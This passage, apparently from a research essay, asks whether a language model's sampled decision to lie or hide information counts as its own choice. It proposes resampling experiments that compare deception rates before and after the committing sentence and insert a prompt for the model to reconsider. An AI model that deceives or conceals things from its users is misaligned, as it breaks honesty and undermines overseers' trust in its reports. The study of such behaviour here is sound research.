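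On the other hand, the model supplied both options and their odds. The sampler can't select a sentence that has zero probability under the weights, and another model might have made this one a million times less likely. People settle difficult choices on a whim too, and we still treat the choices as theirs, especially if they stand by them. Some philosophers hold that a choice is free only if it could have gone the other way with exactly the same past. And if Mele is right that decisions are partly a response to uncertainty, reruns from just before a decision should sometimes come out differently.

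The second case is stronger, provided that the choice holds once the model has made it. Reruns from before the sentence show how open the question was, and reruns from after it show whether the sentence settled anything. If the deception rate after the sentence is only 0.55, the model hasn't settled on the lie, even if the sentence states that it will lie. If the rate is 0.95 and the model plans around the lie in the later text, it treats the lie as settled, even though a random draw helped to produce it. But a lie that appears in one run in a thousand is little evidence of how the model usually behaves, however firmly the model sticks to it in that run.

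Resampling could also test how firmly the model holds to the choice. A researcher could sample a sentence from the model that questions the choice, such as "Wait, should I really hide this?", insert it right after the jump, and have the model continue from there. If the model usually keeps to the lie without being given a new reason for it, the lie is more plausibly the model's own than if the model drops it when prompted to reconsider.
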